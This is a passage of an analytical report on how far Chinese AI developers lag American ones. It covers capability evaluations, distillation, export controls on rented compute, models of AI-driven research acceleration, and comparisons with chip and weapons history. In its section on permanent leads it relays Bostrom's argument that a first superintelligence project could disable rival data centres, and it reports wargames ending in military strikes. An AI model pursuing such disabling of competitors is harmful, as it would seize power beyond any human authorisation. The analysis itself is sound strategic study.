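chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, then scales ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

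The gap varied enormously between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

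CAISI weights five subjects equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, and PortBench is one of two software tests, so the three tests on which V4 fell furthest behind make up half of the overall result. A different choice of subjects would have produced a different lag. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

CAISI can reply that it chose its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek was free to pick flattering ones. Two of the three tests, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are also private, so developers can't easily train for them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many laboratories buy training data to improve their scores on the tests where they lag. That is a good reason to trust private tests more, for American models as well as Chinese ones. CAISI found a similar pattern in its earlier evaluation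 of Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored slightly above GPT-5 on one mathematics test but got 40 per cent on a hacking test where GPT-5 got 74.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises another complaint, that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis' index showed a steady one. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes by tomwong001, finds that the American and Chinese lines in CAISI's chart rise at about the same rate, so even CAISI's evidence for a widening gap looks weak.

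The same notes list the Chinese models in the chart, and the list doesn't include Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1. CAISI calls V4 the best Chinese model it had evaluated, so a model it hadn't evaluated could be better. CAISI also gave every model the same simple software for carrying out tasks and the same limits on how much text it could process. This makes the comparison consistent but may disadvantage a model that works best with other tools.

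A lag of eight months is probably about right for hacking and unfamiliar programming tasks in the spring of 2026, and too long for mathematics. With the five-month lag for Kimi K2.6, this suggests that China was five to eight months behind overall.

### What kept the lag short

The most basic help a follower gets is knowing that something works. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. It didn't explain how it had trained them, but DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. DeepSeek published R1's weights, its trained parameters, so other developers could study the model and build on it. Knowledge now also flows from Chinese developers to American ones. The American company behind the programming tool Cursor built its own coding model on an open Chinese one.

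Chinese developers have also become very efficient with compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier, and Kimi scored about 19 points higher. R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, although the version of Grok 3 that Epoch tested was apparently not a reasoning model. These figures exclude failed experiments and any compute that an American company spent on a model whose answers the Chinese developer used.

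People carry knowledge between companies, but few carry it to China. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research Qian cites. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute to offer. A few who returned now hold important positions, including Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, who is Tencent's chief AI scientist. China also trains many researchers itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and a growing number stay to work.

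Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed channel because it passes on some of the skills that the stronger model's developer paid for. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and it blamed Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains in its K3 model came from its own changes to the model's design. Beijing called such accusations baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explained much of K3's success.

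Some Chinese developers clearly train on American models' answers. Reuters concluded this from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Nobody outside the companies knows how much it helps. ChinaTalk guesses that the lag would roughly double without American models and methods to follow, which is one of the few numerical estimates. Developers that rely on distillation have to wait for the leader to release a model, so distillation can shorten their lag but is unlikely to eliminate it.

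Finally, Chinese developers have had access to a lot of American compute. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that estimated the sixteenfold American advantage, says that compute rented abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* described the renting in early 2025, when ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. Export controls then covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could legally use an Nvidia accelerator in Malaysia that it couldn't import.

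Rented and smuggled chips together therefore make up about 44 per cent of China's compute. At the same think tank's rate for converting compute into months, losing all of these chips would lengthen the lag by a little under three months, from about six and a half to about nine. This assumes that Chinese companies replace none of the chips and that the loss affects all of them equally, and neither is likely.

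### The tightening of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop most of the renting. The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such a customer. Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by using intermediaries or by having a foreign company do the training. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On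 Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it covers models trained for or supplied to Chinese companies.

The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would take about seven months to do the calculations that Epoch estimates went into Kimi K2.5, an older and smaller model than K3. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company could apparently still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places. Those would be useful for serving customers but much less useful for training a large model, which needs closely linked chips.

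Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. American companies are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

American developers had also been tightening access to their models. They now detect and block suspected distillation more effectively, and some hide the reasoning a model goes through before it answers. That reasoning is especially valuable to a rival. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers have become much harder to obtain.

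That report, based on anonymous sources, also describes the first delays. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed the date partly because of the defences against distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size and which it says matches much larger models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its compute abroad. Kimi K4 might then not appear until about mid-2027.

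A longer interval between releases would increase a company's average lag even if each new model started as close to the frontier as before. If every Moonshot flagship arrived three months behind the frontier and releases were six months apart, the company's lag would range from three to nine months and average six. With 12 months between releases, it would range from three to 15 months and average nine. China's lag would grow less, as long as other Chinese developers released good models in between.

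Larger companies are in a better position. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best domestic ones. Even so, Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no other profitable business to support them. They have to keep releasing models to raise money, and a delay that Alibaba could survive might put one of them out of business.

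It is too early to know how much the rule will slow China down. Data-centre operators that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, and nobody yet knows how many Washington will grant. Moonshot is trying to rent compute in Europe, and a consultant quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease it in Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also let in Nvidia H200s reportedly in Hong Kong. UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors by 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, but the total supply might still be too small to meet developers' needs.

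The rule can't have caused the poor Chinese scores of late November, because developers had trained those models before it existed. Z.ai had also fallen behind schedule before the rule could have made much difference, so its first delay is better evidence about distillation than about chips. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably be the first Chinese flagships to show the effect of losing rented compute, and neither is likely to appear before 2027.

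## Would AI systems that do AI research make a lead permanent?

Every lag measured so far comes from a period when people did most of the work of improving AI. If AI systems take over much of that work, a developer's best model becomes its main tool for building the next one, so the leader has the best tool. This is the strongest reason to expect leads in AI to compound more than leads in chips.

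### How a head start could grow

The argument describes a loop:

1. A better model speeds up research by writing code, proposing experiments and analysing results.
2. Faster research produces the next model sooner.
3. The next model speeds up research even more.
4. The leader enters the loop first, so by the time the follower enters it, the leader has a better model and is moving faster.

Chipmaking has a weaker feedback loop than AI might, because the chips a foundry makes don't do its research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI could be different if AI systems supply the extra effort.

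*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capabilities that might follow if AI systems do AI research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. That is close to China's measured lag, so China's chances of catching up depend heavily on whether such a lag would stay small.

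### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a follower makes some progress through its own research and also learns from the leader, through published papers, new staff, distillation or theft. Each year this learning closes a share d of the gap between them:

follower's rate = follower's own rate + d × gap

The further behind the follower is, the more it has to learn and the faster it moves. If the rates stay constant, the gap settles at the size where both advance equally fast:

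gap = (leader's rate − follower's own rate) / d

The time lag is the gap divided by the leader's rate. The numbers in the table are invented, though the starting lag is similar to China's.

| Case | Leader's rate (points a year) | Follower's own rate | d | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 9 | 0.6 | 10 points | 8 months |
| Only the leader doubles its rate | 30 | 9 | 0.6 | 35 points | 14 months |
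| Both double their rates | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 20 points | 8 months |
| The follower learns half as much from the leader | 15 | 9 | 0.3 | 20 points | 16 months |

Halving the flow of knowledge lengthens the lag more than doubling the leader's speed does, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to learn. As long as the rates stay constant, the lag cannot exceed 1/d years, or 20 months if d is 0.6.

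The gap takes time to settle. If only the leader doubles its rate, the gap grows from 10 points to about 21 in the first year, but the time lag rises only from 8 months to about 8.5, because the leader now covers the same distance in half the time. Anyone who tracked only the lag could miss the start of an acceleration.

As long as d stays above zero, the gap can grow without limit only if the leader keeps accelerating and the follower's own research doesn't keep up. Even then, the time lag might stop growing. If the leader's rate of progress doubled every year and the follower's own rate never changed, the lag would settle at about 13 months. But this assumes that the follower keeps absorbing the same share of an ever larger gap, which is hard to believe if it lacks the chips or expertise to use what it learns.

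If d fell to zero, the lag would grow even without any acceleration. At the starting rates of 15 and 9 points a year, it would grow by nearly five months every year. A chipmaker that gets no spillovers faces a similar problem with its costs.

### What the published models assume

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives the same formula for a follower that learns from the leader, then adds AI-run research. In this version, research becomes ten times as productive as models progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The leader makes this progress in 18 months, with the first half taking about 15 months and the second only 3.

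At the start, the follower is six months behind, which is only about 6 per cent of the distance. If it were still six months behind when the leader finished, it would be only about 30 per cent of the way there.

In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. This figure is derived, not measured, from the assumptions that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Halving the flow of knowledge would lengthen those 12 months to 14.9. In a simpler version with constant speeds, cutting the follower's own research by 10 per cent has about the same effect as cutting what it learns from the leader by 10 per cent, so neither is clearly the better target for a leader that wants to stay ahead.

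Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a single developer. They start from the point where AI can replace each of the developer's researchers with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, and assume that nobody pauses to check safety. They give about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

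In their model, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r, which compares the extra research that better software makes possible with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Their median estimate is 1.2, but their range is 0.4 to 3.6. They expect any acceleration to fade as software approaches its limits, and they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

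The main objection is that AI researchers need chips as well as ideas. Someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a new training method works, and a million more AI researchers would still have to share the same computers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics. In the formula, ρ measures how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited thinking can speed up research only so much:

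maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ)

Epoch AI borrowed a value of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. Forethought thinks the value is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would allow at least a 32-fold speed-up. It argues that clever researchers could learn more from small experiments, and that more efficient algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips. It also notes that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase the supply of researchers many thousandfold.

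The last point weakens Epoch's estimate but does not establish a better one. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) within a year, despite bottlenecks and without more hardware.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the strength of the feedback loop, in which AI improves AI research, with the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. The time needed to build each model still limits the speed. If the ratio were 1.5, an invented figure, and each improvement took six months to feed back into research, the effect of a small improvement could double no faster than about every ten months.

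Burtsev also models several developers at once. Their capabilities gradually drift apart when they share little, but if they share a lot, the group as a whole can accelerate even though no member could do so alone. Secrecy may therefore hurt a leader too, because leaders also learn from others. These results come from illustrative settings, so they show what could happen, not how likely it is.

The models treat compute very differently.

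| Model | Role of compute | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Doubles every six months; four times as much research compute doubles the pace | One, which learns from the leader |
| Davidson and Houlden | Stays fixed, but more AI researchers can partly make up for it | None |
| Forethought | Stays fixed and may cap the pace | None |
| Burtsev | Limits what a developer can deploy, but doesn't directly change the strength of the loop | Several, which share to varying degrees |
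| Cunningham and colleagues | May weaken the loop if training or experiments need more of it | None |

Revenue can create another feedback loop, in which a better model earns more money to buy compute for the next one. This loop could widen a lead even if people continued to do all the research. RAND, an American think tank, has modelled when such feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival. Its analysis tracks gaps in technology, use of AI, hardware and, in some cases, capital.

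### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude had led. It also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26 per cent of the total time and now took none, research would be only about 35 per cent faster, because people would still have to do the rest. Speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

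Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to judge whether the loop can sustain itself. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more people or chips. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition is roughly

return to research × productivity gain per index point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. The economists assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

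They estimate the current gain at 9 per cent. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from using AI in engineering. By the end, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

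The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

But the threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Using the tenfold estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed. If research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, the threshold rises. The economists' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is the best guess, but a different choice of published inputs would reverse it.

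The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much it benefits, but the company would be unlikely to give up so much research compute if it saw no benefit.

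### Could followers keep up?

A follower can use AI for research too. If Chinese developers reach a given capability several months after American ones, they can start their own research loop with the same delay. In the simple model, the lag returns to eight months once both sides have doubled their rates of progress.

China may not get the same boost, however, because AI systems need chips to do research. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, America's sixteenfold advantage in compute means that a Chinese laboratory with the same model would work at a quarter of the American pace. China's shortage of chips could therefore matter more once AI does most of the research than it does while people do. With the table's invented numbers, China's lag would be between 8 months, the figure if both sides double their rates, and 14 months, the figure if only the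 leader does.

The shortage could also make leaked ideas less useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped most at large scale. A follower that learned such a method but could not carry out a large training run would gain less from it than the leader did.

Leaks still help a follower that has enough chips. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people played governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, and teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. The results reflect both what informed players found plausible and the designers' rules, so they are weak evidence of how secure real laboratories would be.

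A single theft would not keep a follower level with the leader for long. If the theft closed the gap completely but changed neither side's rate of progress, half the old gap would return within about 14 months when d is 0.6. The follower could gain a more lasting benefit by using the stolen model to do AI research, but again only if it had the chips to run many copies.

The best argument against expecting knowledge to keep leaking is that a leader can keep its strongest models for internal use, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. If this halved what a follower learned from the leader, the follower's lag in the simple model would double to 16 months, which is similar to ChinaTalk's guess about losing access to American models and methods. The leader could still sell weaker models to pay for its research, but it would give up some revenue, and a competitor willing to sell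 a better model could take its customers. Staff who changed jobs would also still take knowledge with them.

Diminishing returns could end the acceleration whether or not secrets leak. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI can improve only one of two necessary steps in training. If the two steps use equal amounts of compute, reducing one step's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress might also speed up mainly in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, which would give the leader a narrower advantage than its test scores suggested.

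### Could a temporary lead be enough?

Suppose that AI-run research triples a developer's rate of progress once its AI systems pass some threshold. With the simple model's starting numbers, the leader passes the threshold first and speeds up from 15 to 45 points a year. The follower passes it about six months later, when the gap has grown from 10 points to about 23, close to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

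The follower's rate then triples too, and its lag returns to eight months. If both sides later slow to their original rates, the gap shrinks back to 10 points. The acceleration does not make the lead permanent, but it temporarily gives the leader a much larger advantage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the first project to reach superintelligence could disable its competitors before they caught up, according to a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022). The project's lead would then last because it had stopped its competitors, even if they could otherwise have caught up.

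Wu replies that a large advantage also has to last long enough for someone to use it. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but did not gain control of the world. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a much more capable AI might find ways to disable a rival's data centres, while American leaders in the 1940s lacked such options against Soviet weapons programmes. Whether a leading state could stop a rival this way depends on computer security, military power and what its government would be willing to do, so no existing model of AI research can settle the question.

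If a leader seemed about to make its advantage permanent, its rival would have a strong reason to attack while it still could. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

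## How well does chip history carry over to AI?

Chip history supports a forecast about AI only if the obstacles that held back latecomers to chipmaking also hold back AI developers. The last column below gives a judgement, not a measurement, of how much each obstacle matters for building frontier AI models.

| Barrier | In chips | In AI | Strength in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning through volume production | Costs and defects fall as a factory makes more wafers | Every copy of a model is identical; practice comes from experiments and users | Weak |
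| Capital cost | $10 billion to $20 billion or more for a factory | Huge data centres at the frontier, but a follower can start smaller or rent | Medium and rising |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | ASML and a handful of other toolmakers | Nvidia, TSMC and three memory makers | Strong |
| Know-how that nobody can write down | Experience of keeping a long process free of defects | Judgement about data, experiments and training | Medium |
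| Customers and software | Designers commit to a foundry years ahead | Many users can switch models quickly, though developers depend on Nvidia's software | Weak for models, strong for chips |
| Difficulty of copying | A stolen design doesn't raise yields | A model is a file, and its answers can help train another | Weak, but rising |

### Where AI followers have it easier

A foundry has to make every wafer well, and it improves by making more of them. An AI developer has to train a good model only once, and can then run as many identical copies as its chips allow, with no equivalent of yield. xAI started in 2023 with no models and caught up with OpenAI in about two years. Rapidus is similarly trying to enter chipmaking at the frontier, but it has not yet made chips in volume.

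AI developers learn from practice, because users expose a model's faults and heavy use gives engineers a reason to find cheaper ways to run it. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which would be closer to a true learning curve, but that advantage comes from having more chips rather than from having outsold a rival.

The two technologies differ most in how easily they can be copied. The Soviet Union bought the complete Yerevan factory but still fell far short of its rated output. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only suitable chips and competent engineers to run it at full strength. Knowledge also spreads without theft. Chipmakers can prevent much of this by refusing to license or collaborate, as Goldberg and colleagues note, but rivals can distill a leading AI developer's model without its consent.

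The leader can still make copying harder. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Copying a model, like buying a factory, also doesn't give a company the knowledge to build the next one.

The difficulty of switching suppliers seems to protect AI leaders less than it protects TSMC. The most popular model in the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025, whereas a chip designer needs years to change foundries. But Cursor is only one product, and it makes switching unusually easy. A bank that has tested one model for its own systems would probably take longer to switch.

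### What AI inherits from chips

Dependence on a few suppliers carries over to AI almost unchanged. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that American export controls are really about AI, with chips as the means. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, and that most of the American ones would be faster. Qian adds that China's other supposed advantages don't make up for this shortfall. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but laboratories still need chips to make use of it.

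In AI, however, a chip shortage mainly delays a developer. SMIC can't print its finest patterns directly without an EUV machine, no matter how much it spends, but a laboratory with too few accelerators can often train the same model more slowly or find a method that needs less computation. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold disadvantage delays a developer by only about 13 months.

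That could change if the minimum rises. Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS paper, thinks the total number of chips in a country matters less than whether one laboratory can gather enough of them. He judged that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. But he also cites estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Even one million would be 40 times the roughly 25,000 used for GPT-4.

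Capital cost is a smaller problem in AI than in chipmaking because developers can rent accelerators, whereas chipmakers don't rent EUV machines. Moonshot has trained its models largely on rented accelerators, mostly abroad. The American rule of November 2026 makes such renting much harder. Chinese developers also lack the profits that let TSMC pay for each new factory. The Straits Times reported that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence told clients China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models are competing in a price war. Beijing could cover those losses, as it has for SMIC.

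The evidence on know-how is mixed. DeepSeek reproduced the main advance in OpenAI's o1 within four months, though OpenAI hadn't explained it, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. If catching up required experience that thousands of people had taken years to build up, it should have been harder. But the work is moving towards things that outsiders can't see. Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and was on course to take 7 per cent by late 2026. Post-training, which teaches the model specific skills, was on course to rise from about 5 per cent to 55.

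AI developers all pre-train on much the same internet data. But post-training needs specialised data and practice tasks, and the Chinese companies that supply them are at a much earlier stage than their American counterparts. This reliance on specialised suppliers may be making AI more like chipmaking, though developers can partly get around it through distillation.

### A check in hindsight

This table shows what someone reasoning from chip history might have expected in October 2022, when Washington introduced its broad controls on chips and chipmaking machines. These expectations are reconstructed in hindsight, not taken from forecasts published at the time.

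| Expectation in October 2022 | Record by November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmaking stays years behind | SMIC is five to seven years behind TSMC in density, compared with four in 2022 | Right |
| Chinese AI accelerators stay years behind | Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia and makes under 4 per cent as much compute | Right |
| Chinese AI models fall behind along with the chips | Chinese developers passed GPT-4 after 14 months, and were five to eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026 | Wrong so far |

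The score of two correct expectations out of three overstates how well chip history carries over to AI, because the first two use chip history to predict chips. Only the third expectation tests whether the pattern holds for AI, and it was wrong.

Even the first two needed some luck. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips of 2022 went well beyond what experts had thought possible, according to CSIS. Other claims were too confident about China's progress. The same paper relayed claims that Huawei was aiming for 5-nanometre production with its own EUV machines by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. In July 2026 China's prototype was still years from production, so chip history was a better guide to EUV than those claims.

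The third expectation could have failed because chip history is a poor guide to AI, or because Chinese developers didn't have to rely on Chinese chips. The second explanation accounts for much of the failure. Of the 4.6 million accelerators in CSIS's projection, about 2.7 million (nearly 60 per cent) were American chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the controls, not counting any chips smuggled or rented abroad. TSMC had also made many of the dies in Huawei's accelerators. So the controls didn't create the situation that the forecast assumed, in which Chinese laboratories had to train on whatever China could make.

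Chinese models may be about to fall further behind. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, but a person familiar with the company's operations told The Business Times that capacity in China could not make up for losing its foreign compute. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports unused computing capacity in Asia since the rules tightened, which suggests that some customers have already lost access. If Chinese models do fall further behind, someone who predicted this in 2022 from the history of chips will have been wrong mainly about the timing.

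The record may also be incomplete. Harithas expects China to hide major advances, which American analysts might then discover a year or two late. That would make China look further behind than it is, though labs that need to impress investors have a strong reason to show what they can do.

### What a dozen cases can show

The history of chip manufacturing includes about a dozen attempts to catch up: seven by countries or regions (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Soviet Union, East Germany, Western Europe and China) and five by companies chasing TSMC (GlobalFoundries, UMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus). These cases overlap. Samsung is responsible for most of South Korea's success in memory and also ranks second among foundries. The Soviet Union and East Germany both failed under a shared planning system and embargo, so they are closer to one observation than two.

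The outcomes also depend on each other. South Korea took the lead in memory from Japan, and customers whom GlobalFoundries turned away had to go to another foundry. When several companies compete to be first, all but one must fail, so we would expect a long list of failed followers in any industry with a single winner, whether or not leads compound.

Failure also means different things across the cases. GlobalFoundries stopped because it expected too little profit, while the Soviet Union kept trying and stayed several years behind. The success rate for the six completed national attempts ranges from one in six to two in three, depending on what counts as success. Only Taiwan's attempt reached the frontier in making advanced processors. Three reached the frontier in some part of chipmaking, or four if ASML's lithography machines count as a success for Western Europe.

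Alliance with the United States looks like the clearest pattern, but the numbers behind it are not convincing. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all succeeded with American cooperation, and no rival has succeeded, though four of the six completed cases were American allies or partners. If alliance made no difference and three of the six countries succeeded at random, all three would come from those four one time in five. Treating the Soviet Union and East Germany as a single case raises the chance to two in five. The pattern is plausible because of a known mechanism, access to foreign technology.

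Japan, South Korea and Taiwan disprove any rule that latecomers can't catch up, but there are too few cases to show how likely a rival is to succeed. If each of the two communist countries had had an independent 50% chance of success, both would still have failed a quarter of the time.

### Nuclear weapons and stealth fighters

Chips are only one of the technologies that states have tried to copy, and others point in different directions.

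The Soviet Union never caught up in chips, but it tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the American programme. China followed in 1964. Much of the difference came from the technology, because a nuclear state needs a limited number of weapons, can ignore the cost of each one and doesn't have to win customers. Harithas draws on this precedent to argue that China doesn't need parity in compute, just as nuclear deterrence doesn't require parity in weapons.

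Training a model resembles building a bomb in that a state gains a lot from succeeding once. Running a model for millions of users, or for thousands of automated researchers, is closer to mass production, because every copy needs chips. Bombs also stay useful for longer than models, since an old bomb can still deter an enemy, but a model that was at the frontier three years ago is of little use against the latest one.

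The history of modern weapons suggests that followers catch up much more slowly. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Imperial Germany's quick success in matching British battleships with China's struggle to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. These components can interfere with one another, and small errors matter. A stealth aircraft can lose much of its protection from radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

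The two political scientists argue that copying is cheaper than inventing only under two conditions. First, the follower must be able to use what it learns, which takes laboratories, machines and experienced staff. Spies told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Second, the knowledge must spread, which it does poorly when it exists mainly as the experience of people who have worked together. The political scientists quote Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

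Success in one technology is a weak predictor of success in another, as Japan's F-2 fighter illustrates. Japan developed the aircraft with American help in the 1980s and 1990s, while it led or nearly led the world in memory chips. Gilli and Gilli cite a judgement that the F-2 was no better than the F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

EUV machines fit this theory almost perfectly. AI models fit it less well, because the theory depends on weapons needing skills and equipment that civilian industry doesn't have. In the First World War, car makers could switch to aircraft, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. AI today looks more like that period, because many kinds of business use the same accelerators and programming tools. Meituan, a delivery company, says it has trained its own large model. Mistakes are also less serious in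 AI, so a model can be worth paying for even if it fails far more often than a fighter engine is allowed to. The Gillis' reply to critics, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), notes that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticizes their explanation, pointing out that export controls, patents and treaties also hold followers back, and that anti-proliferation treaties exist precisely because technical barriers aren't high enough. If so, some of the difficulty comes from policy and could disappear with it. The Gillis' forecast of lasting American superiority is also seven years old, and The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* claims that China has since caught up with the West or overtaken it. That is an opinion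 piece and weak evidence, but it shows that the forecast is now disputed.

### Electric cars, wind turbines and wide use

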